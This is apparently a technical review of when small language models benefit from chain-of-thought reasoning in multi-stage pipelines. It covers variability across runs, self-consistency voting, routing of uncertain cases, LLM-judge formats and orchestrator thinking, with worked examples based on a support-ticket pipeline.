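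The published numbers don't fit this definition. Dividing by *σ* should keep the average run noise across the methods at or below about 1, but the ten published values average 3.2, so only their order is usable. In that order, a single chain of thought gave steadier total scores than direct answers, and self-consistency gave the least steady of all ten methods.

The result for self-consistency is surprising, because taking a vote should even out random differences. One possible reason is that some tasks had no fixed set of answers to vote on, since two correct Python functions or two good sonnets will seldom match word for word. Parsing may also have contributed. When the team wrote clearer prompts and improved the code that read the answers, the average score rose from 0.106 to 0.313 for direct answers, from 0.276 to 0.398 for one chain and from 0.228 to 0.410 for self-consistency. The clearer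 prompts made the methods more accurate but did not make their scores noticeably steadier.

Potatmitis and colleagues also broke down the variation in the scores of individual questions. Differences between whole runs explained only 1.2% of it. Another 24.8% remained unexplained after they accounted for the task, method, question, run and number of tokens. Most of that remainder is probably the same method getting the same question right in one run and wrong in another, a kind of change that does not show up in a total score.

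A clinical study measured agreement on individual questions and got the opposite result for reasoning. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, asked two commercial models 1,192 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. They ran each model three times at a temperature of 0.8, with its thinking mode on and off, and measured how often all three answers were the same:

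| Model | Thinking mode | Accuracy (%) | Same answer in all three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 72.12 | 87.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 72.93 | 78.27 |
| Seed1.5-VL | off | 75.87 | 92.53 |
| Seed1.5-VL | on | 76.03 | 91.69 |

Hong and colleagues report that consistency fell by 8.8% for Gemini and 0.84% for Seed. These figures are percentage points, equivalent to about 105 and 10 questions respectively.

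These figures are easy to convert to run-to-run agreement. Three yes-or-no answers either all match, in which case all three pairs of runs agree, or split two to one, in which case one pair agrees. If *C* is the share of questions on which all three match, then

agreement = *C* + (1 − *C*) / 3

Gemini's agreement fell from 91.4% to 85.5%, and Seed's from 95.0% to 94.5%. Both models also became slightly more accurate, so a builder who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop in agreement. Gemini wrote about five times as many thinking tokens per question as Seed (381 compared with 75). Longer chains may have made its runs more likely to diverge, but two models are too few to tell.

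The two studies' findings are compatible because they measured different things. ReasonBENCH prompted for a chain and tracked the total score, while the clinical study switched on a trained thinking mode and tracked the answer to each question. Their tasks also differed in how much reasoning helped. In ReasonBENCH, the average score doubled with a chain, so reasoning was probably settling many questions that the model couldn't answer directly. On the clinical study's scans, accuracy rose by less than a point, so reasoning had little benefit to offset the randomness it added. This explanation also fits the text classification results from Guo and colleagues, where the spread across five runs usually grew with reasoning on tasks the models could often do without it.

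Running each prompt once is a poor way to choose between prompts. On HotpotQA, the best method in ReasonBENCH beat the second-best in only 77% of paired runs. For a typical method, the 95% confidence interval around the average score was about 5 points wide after three runs, 2.3 after ten and 1.7 after 30. Ten runs are therefore a reasonable compromise for a builder who expects a gain of a few points.

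Potatmitis and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of three commercial models. Higher effort used more tokens but didn't reliably change quality or how much the scores varied. Using a larger model from the same family improved quality and reduced variation.

### Variation at temperature zero

Hosted models' outputs vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, although *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) notes that this setting should in theory make them repeatable. The usual explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

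Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order should change between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the way servers group requests. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the post blames the server's load, which changes unpredictably and changes the size of each batch with it. The process has several steps:

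1. The server handles the shop's ticket together with whatever other requests arrive at about the same time.
2. For a different batch size, the software may split up and add the numbers in a different order.
3. The scores for the next token change very slightly because of rounding.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the other one comes out on top.
5. The model continues from that token, and the rest of the text can take a different course.

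The calculation may repeat exactly for a given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes, but a customer of a hosted service can't choose which batch a request joins. Setting a random seed doesn't help, because it controls only the sampling. Thinking Machines Lab published code for operations that give the same result at any batch size. A shop that runs a small model on its own computer could also process one ticket at a time with fixed software settings, which should remove this source of variation.

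A longer output has more places where two tokens are nearly tied. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes how small differences build up over tokens and conversation turns. At temperature zero, a direct label is therefore likely to vary less than a chain, although two different chains may still end in the same label. In a pipeline, a change in one stage's output also changes the next stage's input, even if every stage runs at temperature zero.

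In ReasonBENCH's temperature test, total scores varied about as much at a temperature of zero as at 0.7. However, the test covered three more elaborate methods and left out direct answers and single chains. One of the three, Fleet of Agents, also makes random choices as it searches for an answer, and these would continue at any temperature. The results show that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee stable scores from a system that makes many model calls, but they provide little evidence about how much a single short stage would vary.

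### Changes in wording

Early evidence suggested that reasoning makes small models more sensitive to irrelevant wording. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, combined openings such as "You are highly intelligent" with closings such as "This will be fun!" to make 60 introductions to the same GSM8K problems. They tried each one with and without chain-of-thought prompting. These are the results on 100 problems:

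| Model | Reasoning | Range of accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | no | 8–11 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 35–44 | 1.83 |
| Llama 2 13B | no | 7–8 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | yes | 41–49 | 1.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | no | 16–18 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B | yes | 62–70 | 1.79 |

With reasoning, adding a cheerful remark to the prompt could raise the score by several points. Without reasoning, the variation in scores was 2.5 to 5 times smaller according to Battle and Gollapudi's own figures, although they describe it as ten times smaller.

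The direct answers may look stable mainly because they were so often wrong. A model that gets about ten problems right with any introduction has few correct answers to lose, and it can't solve the others without working them out. A consistent score of 10% is not a good reason to choose the direct prompt for these problems. The comparison would be more useful with more recent models and a task that small models can do with or without reasoning, such as sorting tickets.

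### Open-ended outputs

Agreement is harder to define when the output is a summary or a list. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, dealt with this by comparing lists of themes from customer feedback. They gave eight leading commercial and open models the same 100 support records and asked three questions, such as what the top five reasons were that customers wrote in. Each model answered each question ten times.

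The team used a separate model to match themes that meant the same thing in different words. If two runs list *K*₁ and *K*₂ themes and *M* of them match, then

theme churn = 1 − 2*M* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂)

Churn is the share of themes that change between two runs on identical records, so if three of five themes match, churn is 0.4. The steadiest model that returned enough valid answers was Claude Fable 5, with a churn of 0.616, and the least steady was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 0.877. More than half of the themes typically changed between runs.

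The exact figures depend on how similar two theme names must be to count as a match. In a second set of runs on 100 records, Fable's churn was 0.357 with a loose rule, 0.552 with the main one and 0.812 with a strict one. Some of the apparent instability is therefore a difference in how a model names or divides its themes, which is still a problem for a shop that tracks complaints from month to month.

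Splitting up the job didn't reduce churn. On 1,000 records, Claude Opus 4.8 had a churn of 0.765 with a single call and 0.841 when ten calls each analysed 100 records and an eleventh combined the results. Neither arrangement came close to stable, even with the best of three prompt wordings, which told the model to use standard labels and fixed rules for ties.

Fixing the themes in advance worked much better. In a third arrangement, an earlier process assigned every record to themes from a stored list, and the model queried those assignments. Churn fell to 0.104, and the number of records under each matching theme was identical in every pair of runs. In the single-call version, those counts differed by an average of 24%.

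Bagal and colleagues measured only stability, so a theme that appeared every time could still be wrong, and rebuilding the list might produce different themes. They also didn't vary whether the models reasoned. The lesson still applies to a pipeline of small models. If the shop wants a monthly report on complaints, the category stage can label each ticket once from a fixed list, and ordinary code can count the labels. A model can then write the commentary, where changes in wording do less harm.

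### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency uses the differences between runs to get a better answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a replacement for the single greedy chain. The program sends the same chain-of-thought prompt several times with sampling turned on, extracts the final answer from each reply, and returns the most common one. It does not compare the chains themselves.

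The effect on both quality and consistency is easy to work out for five chains and two possible answers. If each chain has a probability *p* of being right, the vote is right when at least three of the five are:

P(vote is right) = 10 *p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5 *p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

Let *V* be this probability. The agreement between two single chains is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the agreement between two separate votes of five is *V*² + (1 − *V*)². In per cent:

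| Each chain is right | Vote is right | Agreement, one chain | Agreement, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99.1 | 82 | 98 |
| 70 | 83.7 | 58 | 73 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 31.7 | 52 | 57 |
| 30 | 16.3 | 58 | 73 |

When a single run is correct 70% of the time, voting improves both accuracy and agreement. When a single run is correct 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 31.7% but raises agreement from 52% to 57%. Voting makes the more common answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. A builder who measured only repeatability would see an improvement in both cases.

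The calculation assumes that the five chains are independent, that each has the same chance of being right, and that the program can read an answer from all of them. It also applies to one ticket at a time, so using a stage's average accuracy can mislead. Suppose the category stage always gets half of its tickets right and gets the other half right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 70%, but voting lowers it to (100 + 31.7) / 2 = 65.9%, because accuracy on the harder half falls from 40% to 31.7% and accuracy on the easier half is already 100%.

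With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of chains end in `order_tracking` and 20% in each of the other three labels, a large enough vote will settle on `order_tracking`. This helps most in arithmetic, where a model can make many different mistakes and the wrong answers tend to scatter. On GSM8K, a vote of 40 chains raised UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 4.1% to 7.3%, even though most of its chains were wrong. LaMDA 137B rose from 17.1% to 27.7% and PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Errors on tickets probably scatter less, because if a mention of money leads one chain to `refund`, it may well lead others to the same label.

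Wang and colleagues used 40 chains per question and repeated the procedure ten times. On the arithmetic tasks, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was at most 0.5 points. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain. On GSM8K with PaLM, the best weighted version scored 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted count. The model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong chains, so the weights added little information.

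Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as labels, numbers or dates. It suits the category stage, but not the drafting stage unless the builder has a reliable way to tell whether two replies promise the same thing. It also uses many more tokens, since five chains of 70 tokens add up to 350 for a label that takes about four.

### Sending uncertain cases to another model

The votes can also show which inputs need more attention. In the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct was right on 80% of the questions it answered consistently at a temperature of 0.7, compared with 63% of all questions. A pipeline could accept the consistent answers and send the rest to a stronger model or a staff member.

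In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) tested a version of this in a pipeline for building and querying a knowledge graph, a database of facts linked by named relations. The system ran on one consumer graphics card. For questions that combine several facts, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered five times at a temperature of 0.7. If at least four answers matched, the pipeline accepted that answer. If only two or three matched, it passed the question to GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters. If all five differed, it marked the question as uncertain, though the scores evidently include GPT-OSS's answers to these questions too.

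On 500 HotpotQA questions, these were the shares of answers that matched the reference exactly:

| Method | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Phi-4, one answer | 46.2 |
| Phi-4, vote of five | 49.6 |
| 45% of questions sent to GPT-OSS at random | 52.4 |
| 45% sent to GPT-OSS because of low agreement | 55.2 |
| Either model right, if a perfect judge could choose | 58.8 |

The full system gained 5.6 points over the vote of five. Letting a second model answer many of the questions, chosen at random, gained 2.8 points, so the other half of the gain came from using agreement to choose them. The comparison leaves out GPT-OSS answering all 500 questions alone, so it isn't clear that the pipeline needed Phi-4, except perhaps to save time. By Jourlin's estimate, the full system cost about five times as much as a single answer from Phi-4.

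The total score varied little across three runs (55.2%, 54.6% and 55.2%), as did the share of questions sent to the second model (45.4% to 45.6%). These figures don't show whether the same questions went to the second model each time or got the same answers.

High agreement can also mean that a model makes the same mistake every time. Jourlin looked at 181 questions that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had always got wrong. GPT-OSS answered each question five times, and the vote among its answers was right 21% of the time when at least four matched, compared with 31% when two or three did. Jourlin calls this an "agreement paradox" and compares it with groups of people who influence one another and lose their variety of opinion.

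The evidence for a general paradox is thin. The two percentages come from 18 of 84 questions and 23 of 74, a difference that could be chance. Another model had already failed these questions, so they probably included many with a tempting wrong answer. On the full set of 500, accepting answers with high agreement worked better than choosing at random. Still, if a pipeline accepts every unanimous label, nobody will review its most consistent errors, so the shop should have someone check a random sample of the accepted tickets.

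Asking a model how confident it is may be no substitute for having it answer the same question several times. After Jourlin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the model's stated confidence was 0.95 for every answer, right or wrong.

### Restarting a chain partway through

Ordinary voting fails when most chains reach the same wrong answer. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by testing whether each chain reaches the same answer again. Their method keeps the first 75% of a chain and has the model write a new ending. An answer that stays the same counts for more in the vote than one that changes.

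This works because models repeat right answers more often than wrong ones. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. The gap was much smaller for Nemotron Nano 2, the smallest of the five models at 9 billion parameters, which repeated 45.0% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, Nemotron Nano 2 repeated 69.5% and 43.2%.

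With two possible answers, it is possible to calculate when the method will succeed. Let *p* be the chance that a chain is right, *r*_C the chance that a right answer comes back and *r*_W the chance that a wrong one does. If the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same partial vote and they cancel out. Only the repeated answers can decide the result, so with enough chains the right answer wins when

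*p* *r*_C > (1 − *p*) *r*_W, or *p* > *r*_W / (*r*_C + *r*_W)

An ordinary vote needs *p* to be above 50%. With Nemotron's figures for AIME, the threshold falls to 38%, so the vote would correctly answer a question that the model gets right 40% of the time. With its figures for the science problems, the threshold is 45%, and the vote would still get that question wrong. These thresholds are rough because the repetition rates are averages over many problems, and real problems usually have more than two possible answers.

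Across five models and four benchmarks, the method typically matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, it was also the best signal tested for telling right chains from wrong ones. It did less well with the 9-billion-parameter model, where the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct worked better on three of the four benchmarks.

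Iwase and colleagues used competition problems to test models trained to reason at length, with budgets that started at 250,000 tokens per problem in their main comparison. A ticket stage that writes 70 tokens would never use that many. Restarting one or two chains would be practical, but nobody has shown that the difference between right and wrong answers holds for short chains that choose a label.

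## Stages that score or check other outputs

The last stage of the support-ticket pipeline is a judge, a model that evaluates other outputs. Builders often ask judges to reason before giving a verdict, but the evidence that this helps small models depends on the kind of verdict.

The shop could set up its checking stage in three ways:

- **Pass or fail.** The judge outputs `send` or `hold`.
- **Score one reply.** The judge rates the draft from 1 to 5, and code sends anything rated 4 or more.
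- **Choose between two.** The drafting stage writes two replies, and the judge picks the better one.

Prompts for all three usually call for the explanation first, so that the judge compares the draft's dates and promises with the policy before giving a verdict. Staff can also read the explanation when the pipeline holds a reply.

### Choosing between two replies

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, which tests whether a judge's choices are consistent with one another. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and can declare a tie. In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality.

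SAGE has two measures. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of the 15 pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 judgments that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. TOV also detects circular preferences. A judge that prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders has an IPI of zero, but no ranking fits its choices.

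The main prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict. Feng and colleagues also ran all 13 judges with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. These are some of the IPI results, as percentages of pairs:

| Judge | Easy, explanation first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
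| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |

The paper reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B became 52% worse on the hard set without explanations, meaning that its TOV rose from 6.4 judgments per question to 9.8. Nearly all of that 9.8 comes from sensitivity to order. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one judgment changed, so TOV can't be lower than 15 × IPI, which is 9.7 for this model without explanations. Circular preferences therefore add very little.

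Feng and colleagues call Qwen3-30B-A3B a weaker model, but it has 30 billion parameters. They conclude that weaker judges become less stable without explanations, while top models hold steady or improve. Their results fit this conclusion only loosely. DeepSeek-V3 was less consistent than Qwen3-30B-A3B on the hard set when both gave explanations, yet its consistency improved more than any other judge's when it gave only verdicts. GPT-4o-mini also became more consistent without explanations.

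Of the two judges under 10 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B hardly changed on either set. Llama 3.1 8B became much less consistent on the easy set, where its IPI rose by 65% in relative terms, and slightly less consistent on the hard one. This directly supports letting Llama explain its choices, but it doesn't establish a rule for small models.

A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score of zero on both IPI and TOV, even if its verdicts were poor. Across the 13 judges, lower IPI and TOV correlated with fewer errors on a benchmark with known answers (0.89 and 0.88, respectively). These correlations make SAGE a reasonable way to compare models, but they don't show that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

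Other changes may help more than an explanation. When a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair, IPI on the hard set fell by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that judges otherwise shift their standards from pair to pair. The shop could write the criteria itself, such as whether the reply answers the customer's question and promises only what the policy allows. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for judging also did better, with an IPI of 44.0% on the hard set, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary version.

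### Reading every score's probability

A judge that scores one reply at a time can't be swayed by the order of replies, but information can still be lost when its score is recorded. Before it writes a score, the model assigns a probability to every number on the scale. A program usually keeps only the most likely number, called the mode, and discards the other probabilities. It can instead use the mean, calculated by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

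*TrustJudge* (2025) prints one such distribution on a 1-to-5 scale, with a probability of about 0.62 for a score of 3 and 0.38 for a score of 4. Suppose reply A gets that distribution from the shop's judge. The figures for reply B, and for both replies after a chain of thought, are invented:

| Reply | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, score only | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3 | 3.38 |
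| B, score only | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.75 |
| A, after a chain | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3 | 3.02 |
| B, after a chain | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 3 | 2.98 |

The modal scores tie with or without a chain of thought. Without one, A's mean score is clearly higher, by 0.63. With one, each explanation leads to a score of 3, and the difference in means shrinks to 0.04, which a slightly different chain could reverse.

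With chain-of-thought, the judge's uncertainty appears as variation between chains. If 62% of A's possible chains led to a definite 3 and 38% to a definite 4, the average over many runs would still be 3.38, but a single run would show only one of the two scores. Estimating that average would take many chains, while the score-only prompt gives it in one short call.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with GPT-4o and three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a scale of 1 to 9. They counted a judge as right if it preferred the same response as the benchmark's human label, and gave half a point for a tie. These are the accuracies on the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, in per cent, first with a short explanation before the judgment and then without one:

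| Judge | Scoring, mode | Scoring, mean | Choosing between two, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 → 72.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 72.1 | 63.9 → 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 → 66.0 | 64.6 → 75.2 | 69.7 → 48.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 84.0 | 87.4 → 88.0 | 88.6 → 90.5 |

All three small judges scored outputs better without a chain of thought but were worse at choosing between them. The scoring gain was largest when the program used the mean, as the worked example would suggest. As expected, the score distributions were narrower with a chain. The average standard deviation of Llama's scores on the nine-point scale was about 0.8 points without a chain and 0.5 with one.

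Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without a chain, Llama's modes tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 69% of those. Since a tie already earns half a point, breaking them adds 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 points, nearly all of the 7.1-point difference between the two methods. A shop that has to rank several drafts would benefit directly. For a single draft, it could likewise use the probability of `send` and hold any reply where that is below, say, 0.9. Wang and colleagues didn't test such cut-offs, so the shop would need to set its own using replies that staff have already checked.

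Wang and colleagues suggest that small judges need the explanation when they choose between two responses because comparing both at once demands a more capable model, so the reasoning helps more than the loss of information hurts. The small judges did better, with less computation, when they saw both responses and gave each one a score without explaining. Llama reached 76.8% and Mistral 71.0%, both higher than when they explained and then chose. The first score probably serves as a brief intermediate step.

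The experiment used only one prompt wording for each kind of reasoning. To get judgments without reasoning, the software wrote the start of the small models' replies, as in Ariel and colleagues' forced baseline. An output with no readable score counted as the lowest score, so some of the loss from reasoning may be due to formatting errors in the chain-of-thought outputs.

### Putting the verdict first

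A judge can also give its verdict first and explain it afterwards, or the program can stop the model before it writes the explanation.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used OLMo2-32B to score hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency. Because there were so many texts, they adapted prompts that asked for an explanation and then a score so that the judge scored first. This improved its agreement with human ratings and reduced each judgment from 150 tokens to about 10.

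The paper gives no agreement figures for the original order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. With the score first, agreement was good for toxicity (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.86) and for whether a text covered a given topic (0.78), but only moderate for whether it followed an instruction (0.46). The judge has 32 billion parameters, and rating a sentence's fluency takes little reasoning, so this case is better evidence of the downside of explanations than of how a small model would perform when checking a refund.

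*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) audited a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, alongside the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B. Both made pass-or-fail decisions on whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria. Each judge used three formats: explanation first, verdict first, and verdict only. The audit tested each judge on two subjects with two sources of answers, for eight settings in all.

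Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation was the most accurate approach in five of the eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty explanation can anchor its verdict, and that putting the verdict first prevents this. Asking for the verdict alone gave the most agreement across five repeated calls, as expected from its short output.

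Verdict first also made the judges more lenient. They accepted more of the answers that met a criterion, but also more of those that didn't. Overall accuracy can hide what this would cost the shop. Imagine 100 drafts, of which 90 are fine and 10 contain a mistake:

| Checking stage | Good drafts sent | Bad drafts held | Correct decisions | Bad drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80 | 2 |
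| Verdict first | 81 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 86 | 5 |

The second version is more accurate, but it lets through more than twice as many bad replies. If a wrong promise about a refund is worse for the shop than losing a few minutes of staff time, the shop should prefer the first version.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the explanations supported their verdicts. In the shop's pipeline, a mismatch would be a `send` verdict with an explanation that the draft promises a refund the policy doesn't allow. They used a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check each explanation against its verdict. In seven of the eight settings, it found fewer mismatches when the verdict came first.

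Agreement between the verdict and the explanation is weaker support for verdict-first judging than it seems, because an explanation written after a wrong verdict will tend to match it. When the explanation comes first, a mismatch at least shows that something went wrong, and the pipeline could hold the reply whenever a second check finds one. The model that runs this check can also make mistakes, so staff should read a sample of the mismatches it reports.

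In the audit, checking all the criteria in one call, instead of making a separate call for each, lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings and made the 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient every time. A checking stage that uses a small model to verify the order number, the promised date and the policy would probably do better with three short calls.

### Small judges with a thinking mode

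The findings so far conflict less when grouped by whether the model chooses between answers, scores a single answer or makes a pass-or-fail decision. Llama 3.1 8B did better with an explanation when choosing between two answers, on both SAGE and RewardBench, but worse with one when scoring a single answer. The 3-billion-parameter judge in Zhang and colleagues' audit made pass-or-fail decisions, and an explanation beforehand gave it no consistent advantage.

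All of those explanations were short and came from a prompt. A trained thinking mode may be more useful. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking off and on, showing every pair in both orders. These are the accuracies in per cent, where guessing would score about 50:

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
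|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Reasoning raised each model's score by about 10 points on average. The 4B model also gave the same verdict more often when the order of the answers was swapped, 91.3% of the time compared with 83.4% without reasoning. This is the strongest evidence in favour of reasoning for judges under 10 billion parameters, but it only covers choosing between two answers. The smallest model remained below chance on two of the four categories, so reasoning doesn't make every small model a usable judge.

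The gains from thinking were largest on reasoning problems, where the judge can work out the answer itself, and smallest on safety, where it has to apply a policy. On safety, giving the models a written list of criteria with thinking off raised the 4B model to 95.3% and the 1.7B model to 84.5%, well above their scores with thinking on, but lowered the 0.6B model to 44.0%. Checking a reply against a refund policy is probably closer to the safety questions, so the shop should try clear criteria before it pays for longer reasoning.

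More reasoning may not help a judge that already reasons well. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports accuracies of 96.5% at default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. However, the comparison included GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which is known to be a small model.

Reading another model's reasoning affects a judge differently from reasoning for itself. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged answers written by DeepSeek-V3.1, with and without the reasoning chains that led to them. On one set of questions, it passed 63.8% of the answers without the chains and 93.6% with them, although only about 36% were right. The paper's error rates imply that it passed 57% of the wrong answers without the chains and 91% with them. The shop should therefore give its checking stage the draft, the facts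 and the policy, but not the drafting stage's reasoning.

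## Which stages should reason, and what it does to the whole pipeline

A reply to a customer can go wrong at any stage, so a small change in each stage's failure rate can make a large difference to the whole pipeline. If a pipeline has five stages, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all five are right on 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of inputs.

Now suppose that chain-of-thought prompting raises each stage's accuracy to 97% but makes 3% of its outputs unreadable. Each stage then passes on a correct, readable output 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.1% of the time, and the whole pipeline succeeds on 73.7% of inputs, which is worse than without reasoning. With these accuracies, reasoning helps only if fewer than 1 − 0.95/0.97 = 2.1% of each stage's outputs are unreadable.

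### Retries, repairs and checks between stages

Those figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely when one small model runs every stage, because a confusing message may cause errors at more than one stage. The direct pipeline would succeed 95% of the time if all the errors fell on the same 5% of tickets, and 75% of the time if no ticket had more than one error.

The calculation also assumes that one unreadable output ruins the run, but code can easily detect a parse failure and call the stage again. With one retry and a 3% risk on each attempt, only 0.09% of a stage's outputs stay unreadable. The retry needs sampling, since greedy decoding will probably produce the same broken output again.

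Finally, a later stage may repair an earlier mistake. Let *r*ₙ be the probability that the work is right after stage *n*. If each later stage has a 30% chance of repairing work that has already gone wrong, then

*r*ₙ₊₁ = 0.95*r*ₙ + 0.30(1 − *r*ₙ)

These are the results for five stages under each assumption:

| Pipeline | Succeeds (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 77.4 |
| Reasoning, 3% unreadable, no retry | 73.7 |
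| Reasoning, 3% unreadable, one retry | 85.5 |
| Direct answers, with a 30% chance of repair at each later stage | 87.4 |

A single retry turns a loss of about 4 points into a gain of 8, so a builder who adds reasoning to a stage should also add a retry.

Wrong answers in a valid format are harder to catch, especially as they move through the pipeline. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false statements in a four-stage pipeline for financial analysis. GPT-4o, a large model, detected 72.0% of them at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth. Checks between the stages left 16.2% of the errors in place. Running the same checking tools only at the end left 58.4%, 2.3 points better than no checks.

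Code can easily catch a wrong due date while it is still a field in a record by comparing it with the customer's message. Once the drafting stage has turned the date into an apology for a short delay, the checking stage has to work out what the apology implies about the date.

### Thinking in the orchestrator or in the sub-agents

Reasoning may also be more useful in some parts of a pipeline than in others. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in a system where an orchestrator planned the work and assigned it to three sub-agents. One sub-agent searched the web, one wrote and ran Python code, and one read files. They could communicate only with the orchestrator.

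The team used Qwen3 models and switched thinking mode on separately for the orchestrator and the sub-agents. These are the results when every model had 8 billion parameters, with accuracy in per cent. GAIA is a set of questions that often require tools, and the time is an average over five benchmarks:

| Thinking mode on for | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 7.9 |
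| Sub-agents only | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 8.5 |
| Both | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 10.6 |

Most of the benefit came from thinking in the orchestrator, which added 8% to the average time. Thinking in the sub-agents added 77%.

The number of turns and tool calls explains the difference. An orchestrator that planned first averaged 2.0 turns instead of 3.6 and 1.1 tool calls instead of 2.7, which offset most of the overhead of its thinking. When the sub-agents did the thinking, the system still took 3.8 turns, and each of its about 2.9 tool calls now included its own chain of thought.

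One task was to find what a character says in an online video. Without thinking, the orchestrator called a nonexistent video-analysis tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it found the line with one web search. But thinking sometimes backfired. In another case, the orchestrator concluded that it couldn't reach an online document and gave up without searching for it.

The 8% figure is an average, and the slowdown was larger on some tasks. On GAIA, orchestrator thinking raised the time from 9.5 to 14.9 seconds, or 57%. The average stayed low because the time fell on two of the other benchmarks.

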